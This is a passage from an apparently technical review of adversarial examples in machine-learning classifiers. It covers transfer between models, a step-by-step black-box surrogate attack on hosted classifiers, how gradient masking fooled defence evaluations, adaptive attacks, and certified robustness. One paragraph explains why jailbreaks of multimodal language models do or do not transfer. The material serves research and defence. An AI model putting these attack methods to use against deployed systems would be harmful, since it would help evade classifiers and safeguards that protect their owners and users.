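The perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would mean identical directions). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula is the gradient of the gap between two scores, and a gradient attack should follow that in any linear network, with or without superposition. Stronger evidence is that when the layer had as many units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any perturbation size tested. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct one. With the layer's width fixed, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose.

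Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. When an attack makes such a network mistake a truck for a car, it also raises or lowers the scores of unrelated classes such as ship and horse. The researchers predicted these side effects from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer, but only 0.16 with ten, one per class. The two-unit networks classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-unit networks.

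Strong weight decay produced the same pattern without a deliberately narrow layer, by making the network use fewer dimensions. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6. With weak weight decay, overlaps in the last layer therefore explain little about the attacks, though overlaps in earlier layers might explain more. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

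### Observations that separate the accounts

The accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, it is a property of the data and of the perturbations we allow. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. Several observations help to tell these accounts apart, both from each other and from the idea that adversarial examples are mere faults in training:

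- A network can learn to classify ordinary images from perturbations alone. Useful features in the data predict this, and mere faults do not. Superposition predicts it only if separately trained networks arrange their features in similar ways, since otherwise the new network would learn overlaps that exist only in the old one.
- Some adversarial examples teach a new network nothing, and some arise in data without fragile patterns. Useful features cannot explain these cases. Overfitting explains the black and white images, because stopping the training early made the network robust.
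- Non-robust images are much less useful for training without labels. This is awkward for the view that their features belong to the data alone, but it doesn't favour superposition over other causes within the network.
- Attacks change the scores of unrelated classes in proportions that the overlaps predict. Superposition explains these proportions, while the theory of non-robust features does not specify them. So far, the match is close only in networks that use few dimensions.
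- Widening a layer while keeping the data fixed should make a network more robust if superposition is the main cause. If the main cause is fragile patterns in the data, it should help little, because the patterns would remain just as predictive. The artificial task gave the first result, but a wider image network need not use less superposition, because it may simply store more features.

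## Why adversarial examples transfer between models

Networks trained separately on the same task often misclassify the same altered images. An attacker who cannot see a model's parameters can therefore make adversarial examples using a surrogate model and submit them to the target. The success rate varies widely with the pair of models and the attack, and published rates also differ because researchers count success in different ways.

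### Counting transfers

Let f be the target, meaning the hidden model, and let x′ be the altered version of an image x that an attacker made on a surrogate. If y is the correct label, the transfer rate is

(number of images with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of images with f(x) = y).

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, use this definition because it leaves out images that the target got wrong before the attack. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, instead use the share of all altered images that the target misclassifies.

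Suppose a target classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. An attacker alters all 1,000 on a surrogate, and the target now gets 300 wrong, including the 100 it had wrong already. The same attack then has several possible transfer rates:

| What we count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 errors | All 1,000 altered images | 30% |
| The 200 new errors | The 900 images the target had right | 22% |
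| The 190 new errors on images that also fooled the surrogate | The 720 images the target had right and that fooled the surrogate | 26% |
| The 18 new errors with the label the attacker wanted | The 900 images the target had right | 2% |

The last row is for a targeted attack, where a drop this large is typical. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that transferable untargeted examples are easy to find for large image models, but targeted examples rarely keep their intended label on another model.

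The permitted size of the perturbation matters just as much. In one of Papernot and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the transfer rate was 22.35% with an L-infinity limit of 0.25 and 85.22% with a limit of 0.5. A limit of 0.5 would let an attacker turn any digit into a uniform grey square, so the second figure is weak evidence about small changes.

### The surrogate attack

Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who can submit inputs to a hidden model and see only the labels. Their attack works as follows:

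1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Choose a design for the surrogate that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the inputs to the hidden model and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate on these labels.
5. Make one new input from each existing one, x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_c(x)), where c is the label the hidden model gave x, F_c is the surrogate's output for that class, and λ is a small step such as 0.1.
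6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, doubling the collection each time.
7. Make adversarial examples on the surrogate, for instance with the fast gradient sign method, and submit them to the hidden model.

Step 5 places the queries where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so that the surrogate learns where the hidden model's decision boundaries are. When the researchers queried the hidden model with random noise instead, their surrogates failed to learn.

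They tried the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on data its customers uploaded. The classifier it built from MNIST digits was 94.97% accurate. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times, which gave 6,400 labelled images for training a surrogate. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on that surrogate. Starting instead from 150 MNIST test images, which would come to 9,600 after six doublings, raised the rate to 84.24%. Both rates include the roughly 5% of digits that the classifier would have got wrong anyway.

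Similar attacks with logistic regression surrogates produced error rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. Both hidden models were digit classifiers that the researchers had created in their own accounts. The results showed in 2016 that the attack was practical, but they do not indicate the error rates it would produce on current commercial systems.

An attacker can also use fewer queries by generating new inputs from only a random selection of the existing ones after the first few rounds. With 100 starting images, three normal rounds and 400 new inputs in each of the next three, the total number of queries falls from 6,400 to 2,000. The attack works even if the hidden model has no gradients, because the attacker uses the surrogate's. Wiyatno and colleagues note that the method also works against decision trees and against nearest-neighbour classifiers,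 which label an input by comparing it with stored examples.

Across the nine surrogate designs that Papernot and colleagues tested, the transfer rate ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%, and the best surrogate had the same design as the hidden model. They conclude that the surrogate's design has a "limited impact", but it seems to matter more than that to an attacker.

### Aligned gradients

If two models have similar gradients, a step that raises one model's loss should also raise the other's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, make this precise. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and let ĝ be the surrogate's. For a small perturbation d,

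target's loss at x + d ≈ target's loss at x + d · g.

Under an L2 limit ε, the best attack on the surrogate is a step of length ε along its own gradient, d = εĝ/‖ĝ‖. Putting this into the formula gives the increase in the target's loss:

ε(ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would step along g and raise the loss by ε‖g‖, so the transfer attack achieves a fraction cos θ of the white-box effect.

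The three-input model from the section on attacks computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.7, which is 0.5 for the input (0.7, 0.2, 0.4). A white-box perturbation of length 0.16 lowers this score by 0.60, which is enough to change the answer. A surrogate with weights (1, −2, 2) has a weight vector whose cosine with the original model's is 0.89. A perturbation of the same length computed from that surrogate lowers the original model's score by 0.53, so the attack still works. Another surrogate, with weights (2, 0, 1), ignores the second input, and its cosine with the original model is 0.60. A perturbation of the same length computed from this surrogate lowers the original model's score by 0.36, so the attack fails.

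Under an L-infinity limit, the surrogate with weights (1, −2, 2) would give the same perturbation as the target, because the perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, and all three match.

The formula also contains the length of the target's gradient, ‖g‖. A target with a large gradient is easier to attack from any surrogate, and complex, weakly regularised models tend to have larger gradients. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker trained it on a different sample of the same data. A very flexible surrogate can have many small peaks in its loss that depend on accidents of its training set. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may fail on a model that lacks it, so simpler surrogates tend to produce examples that transfer better.

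Demontis and colleagues tested these predictions on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, using models that included support vector machines, random forests and neural networks, and report that the results agree with their analysis. For the digits, they trained the surrogate and the target on separate sets of 5,900 images, so transfer did not require shared training examples. The derivation is reliable only for small perturbations or nearly linear losses. They also warn against comparing the complexity of models that use different learning algorithms.

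Transfer also depends on how far the attack perturbs the input. In the 2013 experiments, the smallest successful perturbations transferred poorly until the researchers enlarged them. Demontis and colleagues use the full permitted distance from the start, so that the surrogate misclassifies the input with as much confidence as possible.

### Common features and common directions

Separately trained models may have similar gradients because they learn the same non-robust features, which are present in the data and help to predict the labels. An attack that reverses such a feature in the surrogate would then also reverse it in the target, even if the two models have different designs. Nakkiran's results support this explanation, because his adversarial examples that avoided patterns shared with other networks almost never transferred. Superposition could also align the gradients, but only if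 separately trained networks arrange their features in similar ways.

Two models may share many harmful directions. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues look for perturbations at right angles to one another that each raise the loss by at least γ within an L2 limit ε. To a first approximation, a perturbation of length ε can do this only if the gradient g has a component of at least γ/ε along the perturbation's direction. The squares of the gradient's components along directions at right angles cannot add up to more than ‖g‖², so the number of directions is at most

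(ε‖g‖/γ)².

If the best attack raises the loss by five times the required amount, there is room for 25 such directions.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) reports that Tramèr and colleagues found transferable examples spanning a space of about 25 dimensions, and argues that the more dimensions two models' spaces have, the more likely they are to intersect. But dimension alone cannot explain the overlap, because two 25-dimensional spaces placed at random in the 784-dimensional space of digit images would almost certainly share no direction. Something must align them, and features learned from similar data are a plausible candidate.

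*PubDef* (2023) provides some direct evidence of shared directions. It takes 264 adversarial examples made from a CIFAR-10 image on various source models and measures how much of their variation a few principal directions can account for. It finds some evidence of a low-dimensional space when the source models had been trained to be robust, but shows this analysis for only three images.

### Changing the input or changing the representation

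An attack can also alter the numbers inside a network. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that changes to the raw data can transfer between models, whereas changes to internal representations generally cannot. Their argument starts with a network that computes a list of internal numbers φ(x) and combines them with weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second network may have internal numbers Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel when the output is computed, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore changes both outputs by the same amount.

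By contrast, adding the same perturbation δ to both networks' internal numbers changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. Suppose the first network represents an image as (3, 1) and has weights (1, 1), while the second represents the same image as (1, −3) and has weights (1, −1). Both give a score of 4. Adding (−1, −1) to the internal numbers of each network lowers the first score to 2 but leaves the second at 4.

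If Q is a random rotation, the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is again a cosine, now of the angle between w and Qw. Its average is zero, so the attack is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Ignoring sign, the average size of the fraction is about √(2/(πH)) for H internal numbers, or 3.5% when H is 512. This average falls in proportion to 1/√H, much more slowly than the exponential decline in harm that Gupta and colleagues describe. The chance of a strong effect does fall exponentially with H.

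Real networks don't compute exactly the same function, and their representations needn't differ by a random rotation. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ten copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting values. Universal perturbations of the images worked about as well on new copies as on the ones the researchers had attacked, or slightly less well. Perturbations of the internal layers transferred much less, although some first-layer perturbations occasionally worked. The perturbation limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the largest limit would let an attacker replace the image entirely, so the experiment is better evidence of the contrast between the two kinds of attack than of the effect of small changes to images.

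Gupta and colleagues developed the argument to explain why some jailbreaks, inputs that make a language model answer requests it should refuse, transfer between models and others do not. Text jailbreaks often transfer, but two earlier studies could not get image jailbreaks to transfer between models that read both text and images. Gupta and colleagues made text jailbreaks on two such models at a time and tested them on 14 others, where their success ranged from 0 to 100%. They suggest that an image acts like a change to these models' internal representation, because an adapter converts it into numbers for the language model. They also found that image jailbreaks can transfer between models whose representations are similar enough. This exception fits the mathematics, but it means that an attacker cannot tell from the type of input alone whether an attack will transfer.

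### Robust surrogates

Training a network to resist attacks can make it a better surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet photographs on four small networks, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The targets were eight larger networks, also in both versions. The attack followed gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the photograph, and could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness steps out of 255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the altered images, so a lower figure means stronger transfer.

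| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Switching to adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of both kinds of target, especially the adversarially trained ones. This is plausibly because these surrogates rely less on fragile patterns of their own, so an attack on them has to change features that other networks also use.

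Awad and colleagues also claim that robust surrogates work better against robust targets than against ordinary ones. The table is weaker evidence for this, because it reports accuracy on all the altered images, including those the target would have got wrong without an attack. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which could explain part of the difference between 13.16% and 26.58%. The comparison between surrogates avoids this problem because each surrogate is tested on the same targets and original photographs.

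### The pair of models

To find out which similarities matter, Mamede and colleagues trained 60 deepfake detectors. Deepfakes are images of people that were manipulated or generated with AI. There was one detector for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of deepfakes. They attacked each detector with a version of AutoAttack and with a Carlini-Wagner attack averaged over small rotations, shifts and other transformations. They then tested the adversarial examples made against each detector on the other 59, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs of detectors for each attack.

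AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack both succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detectors they were made on, but their average transfer rates were only 7.21% and 19.52%, respectively. The next table shows how many percentage points higher the transfer rate was when the surrogate and target shared a characteristic, with Mamede and colleagues holding the other recorded differences between the two models fixed.

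| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner with transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Deepfake training set | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family (convolutional network or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The best surrogate therefore depends on the attack as well as the target. Many developers start from publicly available pretrained networks, so an attacker may be able to choose a surrogate with the same pretraining as the target without knowing anything else about the target. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere, since Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once. Many of the detectors also performed poorly on types of deepfake they had not been trained on, so some images may have been close to the decision threshold and easy to push across it.

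Transfer can also fail almost completely. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, studied eight classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They made 500 adversarial examples for each classifier with ADBA, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, then printed and scanned the examples and tested them on the other classifiers. CaiT, a transformer, misread 40.8% of the examples made for a linear support vector machine. But VGG16, a convolutional network, misread none of the examples made for six of the other classifiers and 0.2% of those made for the seventh.

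Acharya and colleagues conclude that no model is completely immune, but their evidence for VGG16 is one misread image out of 500. VGG16 also misread 1.7% of unaltered scans, so the attack may not have caused that error. Another classifier had an error rate of exactly 50% on the examples from every other model. Half the bubbles were blank and half were filled, so a classifier that gave the same answer every time would have the same error rate. The result may therefore reflect a fault in the test.

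The error rate also depends on the direction of transfer. Examples made for the network ResNet20 caused an error rate of 18.4% in a classifier called ProtoPNet-VGG16, but examples made for ProtoPNet-VGG16 caused an error rate of only 0.6% in ResNet20. However, ResNet20 correctly read all the printed examples made for it, so the low rates are partly due to printing and scanning, which destroyed the perturbations. They don't prove that the classifiers shared no weaknesses.

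### What an attacker can predict about an unseen model

An attacker cannot calculate cos θ in advance, because that requires the hidden model's gradient. Success on the surrogate is a poor guide to transfer, as the deepfake detectors show, and so is the surrogate's accuracy. Acharya and colleagues also ran surrogate attacks without printing, using 32,000 labelled images for each target. Their surrogate for CaiT classified 99.8% of ordinary bubbles correctly, yet CaiT made no errors on the surrogate's adversarial examples when each pixel could change by up to 16 brightness steps. Their surrogate for ResNet20 was only 92.1% accurate, but its examples cut ResNet20's accuracy to 50% at the same limit. When the limit was 8 steps, the ResNet20 examples caused no errors.

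Cox and Bunzel suggest that owners test a model with several surrogates, some similar to it and some different, but this is still a proposal. They measure similarity by centred kernel alignment, a score between 0 and 1 for how alike two networks' internal responses to the same inputs are. A model's owner can calculate this score, but an outsider cannot, because it requires the model's internal outputs.

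An attacker with no access to the target model can still make reasonable guesses about which attacks will transfer. An untargeted attack is more likely to work than a targeted one, and a surrogate that shares the target's pretraining, design or data is usually better than an unrelated one. But these guesses are about average success over many inputs, so the attacker can't use them to determine whether a particular example will work.

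Feedback from the target changes this, because the attacker can keep trying. For each deepfake, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any example from a pool of surrogates fooled the target. They excluded surrogates with the target's exact design or its complete set of training deepfakes, which left 60 or 80 attempts per image, depending on the target. On average, at least one attempt succeeded for 64.48% of the images that the target had originally classified correctly. An attacker who could submit only one example per image couldn't tell which to choose.

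## Defences, how they are tested and what they cost

Keeping a model's parameters secret offers limited protection, because attackers can use surrogate models and repeated queries. The owner has to make the model itself harder to fool, and training it on adversarial examples has the best record of doing so.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low after the worst permitted change to every input:

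minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x + d, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Mądry and colleagues solved the inner problem approximately with projected gradient descent (PGD). Their training loop for CIFAR-10 went as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Start from a random point within the limit around each image and run PGD against the network as it currently stands. They took seven steps of two brightness levels each, with a limit of eight levels.
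3. Compute the loss on the altered images, still with the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower this loss.
5. Go on to the next batch and make new perturbations, because the old ones targeted a network that has since changed.

Step 3 treats each perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

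The four-pixel pictures show why adversarial training changes what a model learns. A bright picture (0.75, 0.65, 0.75, 0.65) has a stripe score of 0.2 and a total brightness 0.8 above the threshold of 2. In ordinary training, a model can use either number and push its loss towards zero by multiplying its weights. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.06 can lower either number by 0.24, to −0.04 for the stripes or 0.56 for the brightness. Under attack, multiplying the weights by ten raises the stripe model's loss from 0.71 to 0.91 but lowers the brightness model's loss from 0.45 to 0.004, so adversarial training leads the model to rely on brightness.

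The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with a single signed step at a large limit, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though they could learn the task in ordinary training.

The best digit network was 98.8% accurate on clean images and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack, with a perturbation limit of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the training that produced the 45.8% robust accuracy mentioned earlier lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training.

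Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The protection extended to patterns with a new structure, but not to new colours.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other early defences seemed to need less computation and work better. One of them, defensive distillation, first trains a network with its scores divided by a constant T, which makes its probabilities less extreme. These probabilities then replace the labels, so the label for a handwritten 7 might become "90% seven, 8% one, 2% other". A second network of the same design is trained on these softer labels, again with the division by T, and then used without it. In the original tests, defensive distillation cut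 the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Distillation trains a second network with its scores divided by T, so the network learns very large scores to compensate. Removing the division after training makes the gradient of the usual loss vanish, which stopped older attacks but did not remove the adversarial examples. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that the Carlini-Wagner attacks still succeeded on every image. High-confidence adversarial examples made on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one.

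This is gradient masking, and rounding is a simple example. If the striped four-pixel model first rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1, a tiny change to the picture (0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5) no longer affects the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot start. But the old adversarial example (0.54, 0.56, 0.54, 0.56) still fools the model. It now rounds to (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6), which scores −0.2, so the model is wrong by a wider margin than before.

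Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that the ICLR conference had accepted that year. All nine claimed or suggested white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, which arose in three ways:

- A step such as rounding makes the gradient zero, missing or wrong. The attacker runs the real model forwards, but computes the gradient as if a smooth step had taken its place. In the four-pixel case, treating rounding as no change at all gives back the original gradient and the original attack.
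- The defence alters each input at random, so the gradient for one random draw is misleading for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws, as in attacks on printed objects.
- The defence runs a long chain of computations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker replaces the chain with an approximation, or searches over different variables that avoid it.

Athalye and colleagues used these methods to defeat six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The table compares some of the accuracies under attack reported in the original papers with those under the new attacks.

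| Defence | Images | Originally reported | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Strongest of five image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (replaces the image with a more probable one nearby) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The network of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not mask gradients, and it kept an accuracy of 47%, in line with the original claim. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but the new attack cut this to 30%, because the network had trained against an attack too weak to find its vulnerabilities.

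A defence may be masking its gradients if a black-box attack works better than a white-box one, since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. Other signs are that random guessing finds adversarial examples a gradient search misses, that one large step works better than many small ones, or that an attack with no size limit sometimes fails, even though it could replace the whole image. The combined thermometer defence showed the first sign, because examples transferred from another network had already cut its accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under the white-box attack.

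### Detectors

A detector is designed to recognise altered images and reject them, rather than classify them correctly. But an attacker who knows about the detector can search for an altered image that the detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong.

Some detectors fail even against attacks that were not designed to evade them. Athalye and colleagues tested one that judges an input by its distances to neighbouring examples. It missed high-confidence adversarial examples that they had made using only the classifier.

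Feature squeezing compares the model's predictions before and after simplifying the image, for example by reducing the number of colours, and treats a large difference as a sign of an attack. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks that defeated this method and a combination of several other detectors with only small changes to the images. The combination was not much stronger than the individual detectors. A possible explanation is that one perturbation can evade all of them at once.

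### Testing with an informed attacker

By 2020 most researchers knew that they should test their defences with attacks designed for them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of papers doing this rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, reduced the accuracy of every one well below the reported figure, and found that most added no robustness.

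The attacks needed no new techniques. Many of the original tests had reused attacks designed for earlier defences without adapting them. Others maximised a loss that could be high even when the model's answer was right, so even a perfect search might have failed to fool the model. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero, which made the network's output jump unpredictably and left the gradient useless. To get past detectors, Tramèr and colleagues often chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the image under attack until a layer inside the network responded to both in the same way.

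Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. But they reported on every defence they chose, and in all but one case the researchers who had proposed it acknowledged that the attack worked.

These cases showed that researchers must test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is final, with full knowledge of it and restricted only by the threat model. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker knows the probabilities but not the particular draws. Testers also shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing time, because making the same attack ten times slower doesn't make the model more robust.

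Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test, so a good result under AutoAttack is not enough.

### Certified robustness through randomised smoothing

Attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas a proof can rule out every perturbation up to a given size. Randomised smoothing is the best-known way to obtain such a proof for large networks, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established its standard form in 2019. It replaces the network's single answer with a vote:

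g(x) = the class that the network gives most often to noisy copies of x,

where the noise adds to each pixel an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

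The proof works because moving the image a short distance shifts all its noisy copies by the same distance. The old and new clouds of copies largely overlap, so the vote can't change suddenly. It changes fastest if all the copies with other labels lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Then a move of length r lowers the winning label's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half at r = R. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to predict the distance to a network's nearest error, assuming a flat boundary. The guarantee for the vote doesn't need that assumption, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

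Suppose σ is 0.5, and the network labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph "cat". The true share might be slightly lower than 91%, so we use a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence, which is about 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If an attacker moves the image by 0.3, "cat" will still get at least 75% of the vote.

The certificate guarantees that the answer "cat" is stable, not that it is correct, so it can hold even if the photograph shows a dog. It covers only the vote, and the underlying network may be easy to fool without the noise. Because the calculation relies on a sample, the certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

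The guarantee also depends on how we measure the perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, far outside the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies received the same label, the radius would be only 1.60. Rotating the image or putting a sticker on it usually exceeds the radius too. More noise can increase the radius, but the network then has to recognise noisier images, which tends to lower its accuracy on clean ones. The owner also has to run the network thousands of times for each image.

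### The present figures

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 defended models on the RobustBench leaderboard with that of ordinary models. The most robust defended model for CIFAR-10 at the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The comparison dates from July 2026, but the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024.

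The last two columns of the table give the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary network of matching design.

| Images and limit | Models | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, robust | Mean loss, all matches | Mean loss, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
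| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 | 8.52 |

About half of the matches are approximate, because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design as the defended one. This matters most for CIFAR-100, where only 10 of the 38 models have an exact match. The ordinary networks' accuracies come from published sources, so differences in training methods may also affect the results. About a quarter of the defended CIFAR-10 models had extra training data, which may hide part of the accuracy lost to the defence.

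The average defended CIFAR-10 model is 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than its ordinary counterpart. It misclassifies about 12.5% of them instead of roughly 5%, or about 2.5 times as many. The owner accepts these extra errors every day for a defence that helps only during an attack.

### A ceiling near 90%

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since 2017, partly because researchers trained larger networks on more images. To see how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images. They fitted the loss with a formula that included

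L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. Further terms allowed for the quality of the artificial images. With perfect images, the predicted robust accuracy levelled off near 90%.

The formula helped them divide their computing budget between parameters and images. One of their networks reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, about a percentage point more than the previous record holder they compared it with, using less than a third of the parameters. Their best network reached 73.71%. But they estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times what their best network needed. That would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the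 fastest chips of 2024. The prediction extends so far beyond the experiments that the exact ceiling is uncertain, but it suggests that simply scaling up current methods is impractical.

The researchers also tested whether people could do better than their best network, which misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify those 2,629 images, and the people averaged about 64% correct. If people would get all the other images right, their accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%.

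Of the 2,629 images, 727 counted as invalid because too few of the four participants could identify the original class. For 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. A network that correctly names what such an image now shows still loses a point on the benchmark, as with a 4 redrawn as a 9. Removing the invalid images raises the best network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

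The close match between the human figure and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. Only three people took part, all from the research team, and the images had fooled one particular network. An attack on a different network would produce different images. The study is stronger evidence for invalid images in the benchmark than for a limit of exactly 90%.

Larger scale also helps networks without adversarial training, at least against visible changes. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models on pictures altered in ways such as added patterns, pasted objects, blur and changes of artistic style. The attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for models with ten times more training data, and 13.4 points lower for models ten times larger. The models with more data were usually larger too, so these figures do not cleanly separate the two effects. The attacks also did not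 use the models' gradients, so the results are weak evidence about robustness to small perturbations optimised against a particular network.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) gives the best-known theoretical example. In a version with convenient numbers, the label is +1 or −1, and each input contains one strong clue and 100 weak ones. The strong clue equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak clue averages 0.3 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1.

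A model that averages the weak clues is right 99.9% of the time, because their random errors mostly cancel. But an attacker who can change every clue by 0.6 can move the weak clues' average from 0.3 to −0.3, which cuts the model's accuracy to 0.1%. The strong clue is always +1 or −1, so the same attacker cannot reverse its sign. A model that uses only this clue is right 95% of the time with or without this attack.

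No model can combine the advantages of both. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 99%. The strong clue is misleading in 5% of cases, and the model must get at least four-fifths of these right by following the weak clues instead, or its total errors would exceed 1%. The attacker can take an input whose strong clue is correct and reverse its weak clues. The model can't distinguish this from an input from the other class with a misleading strong clue, so it follows the weak clues and gets the answer wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

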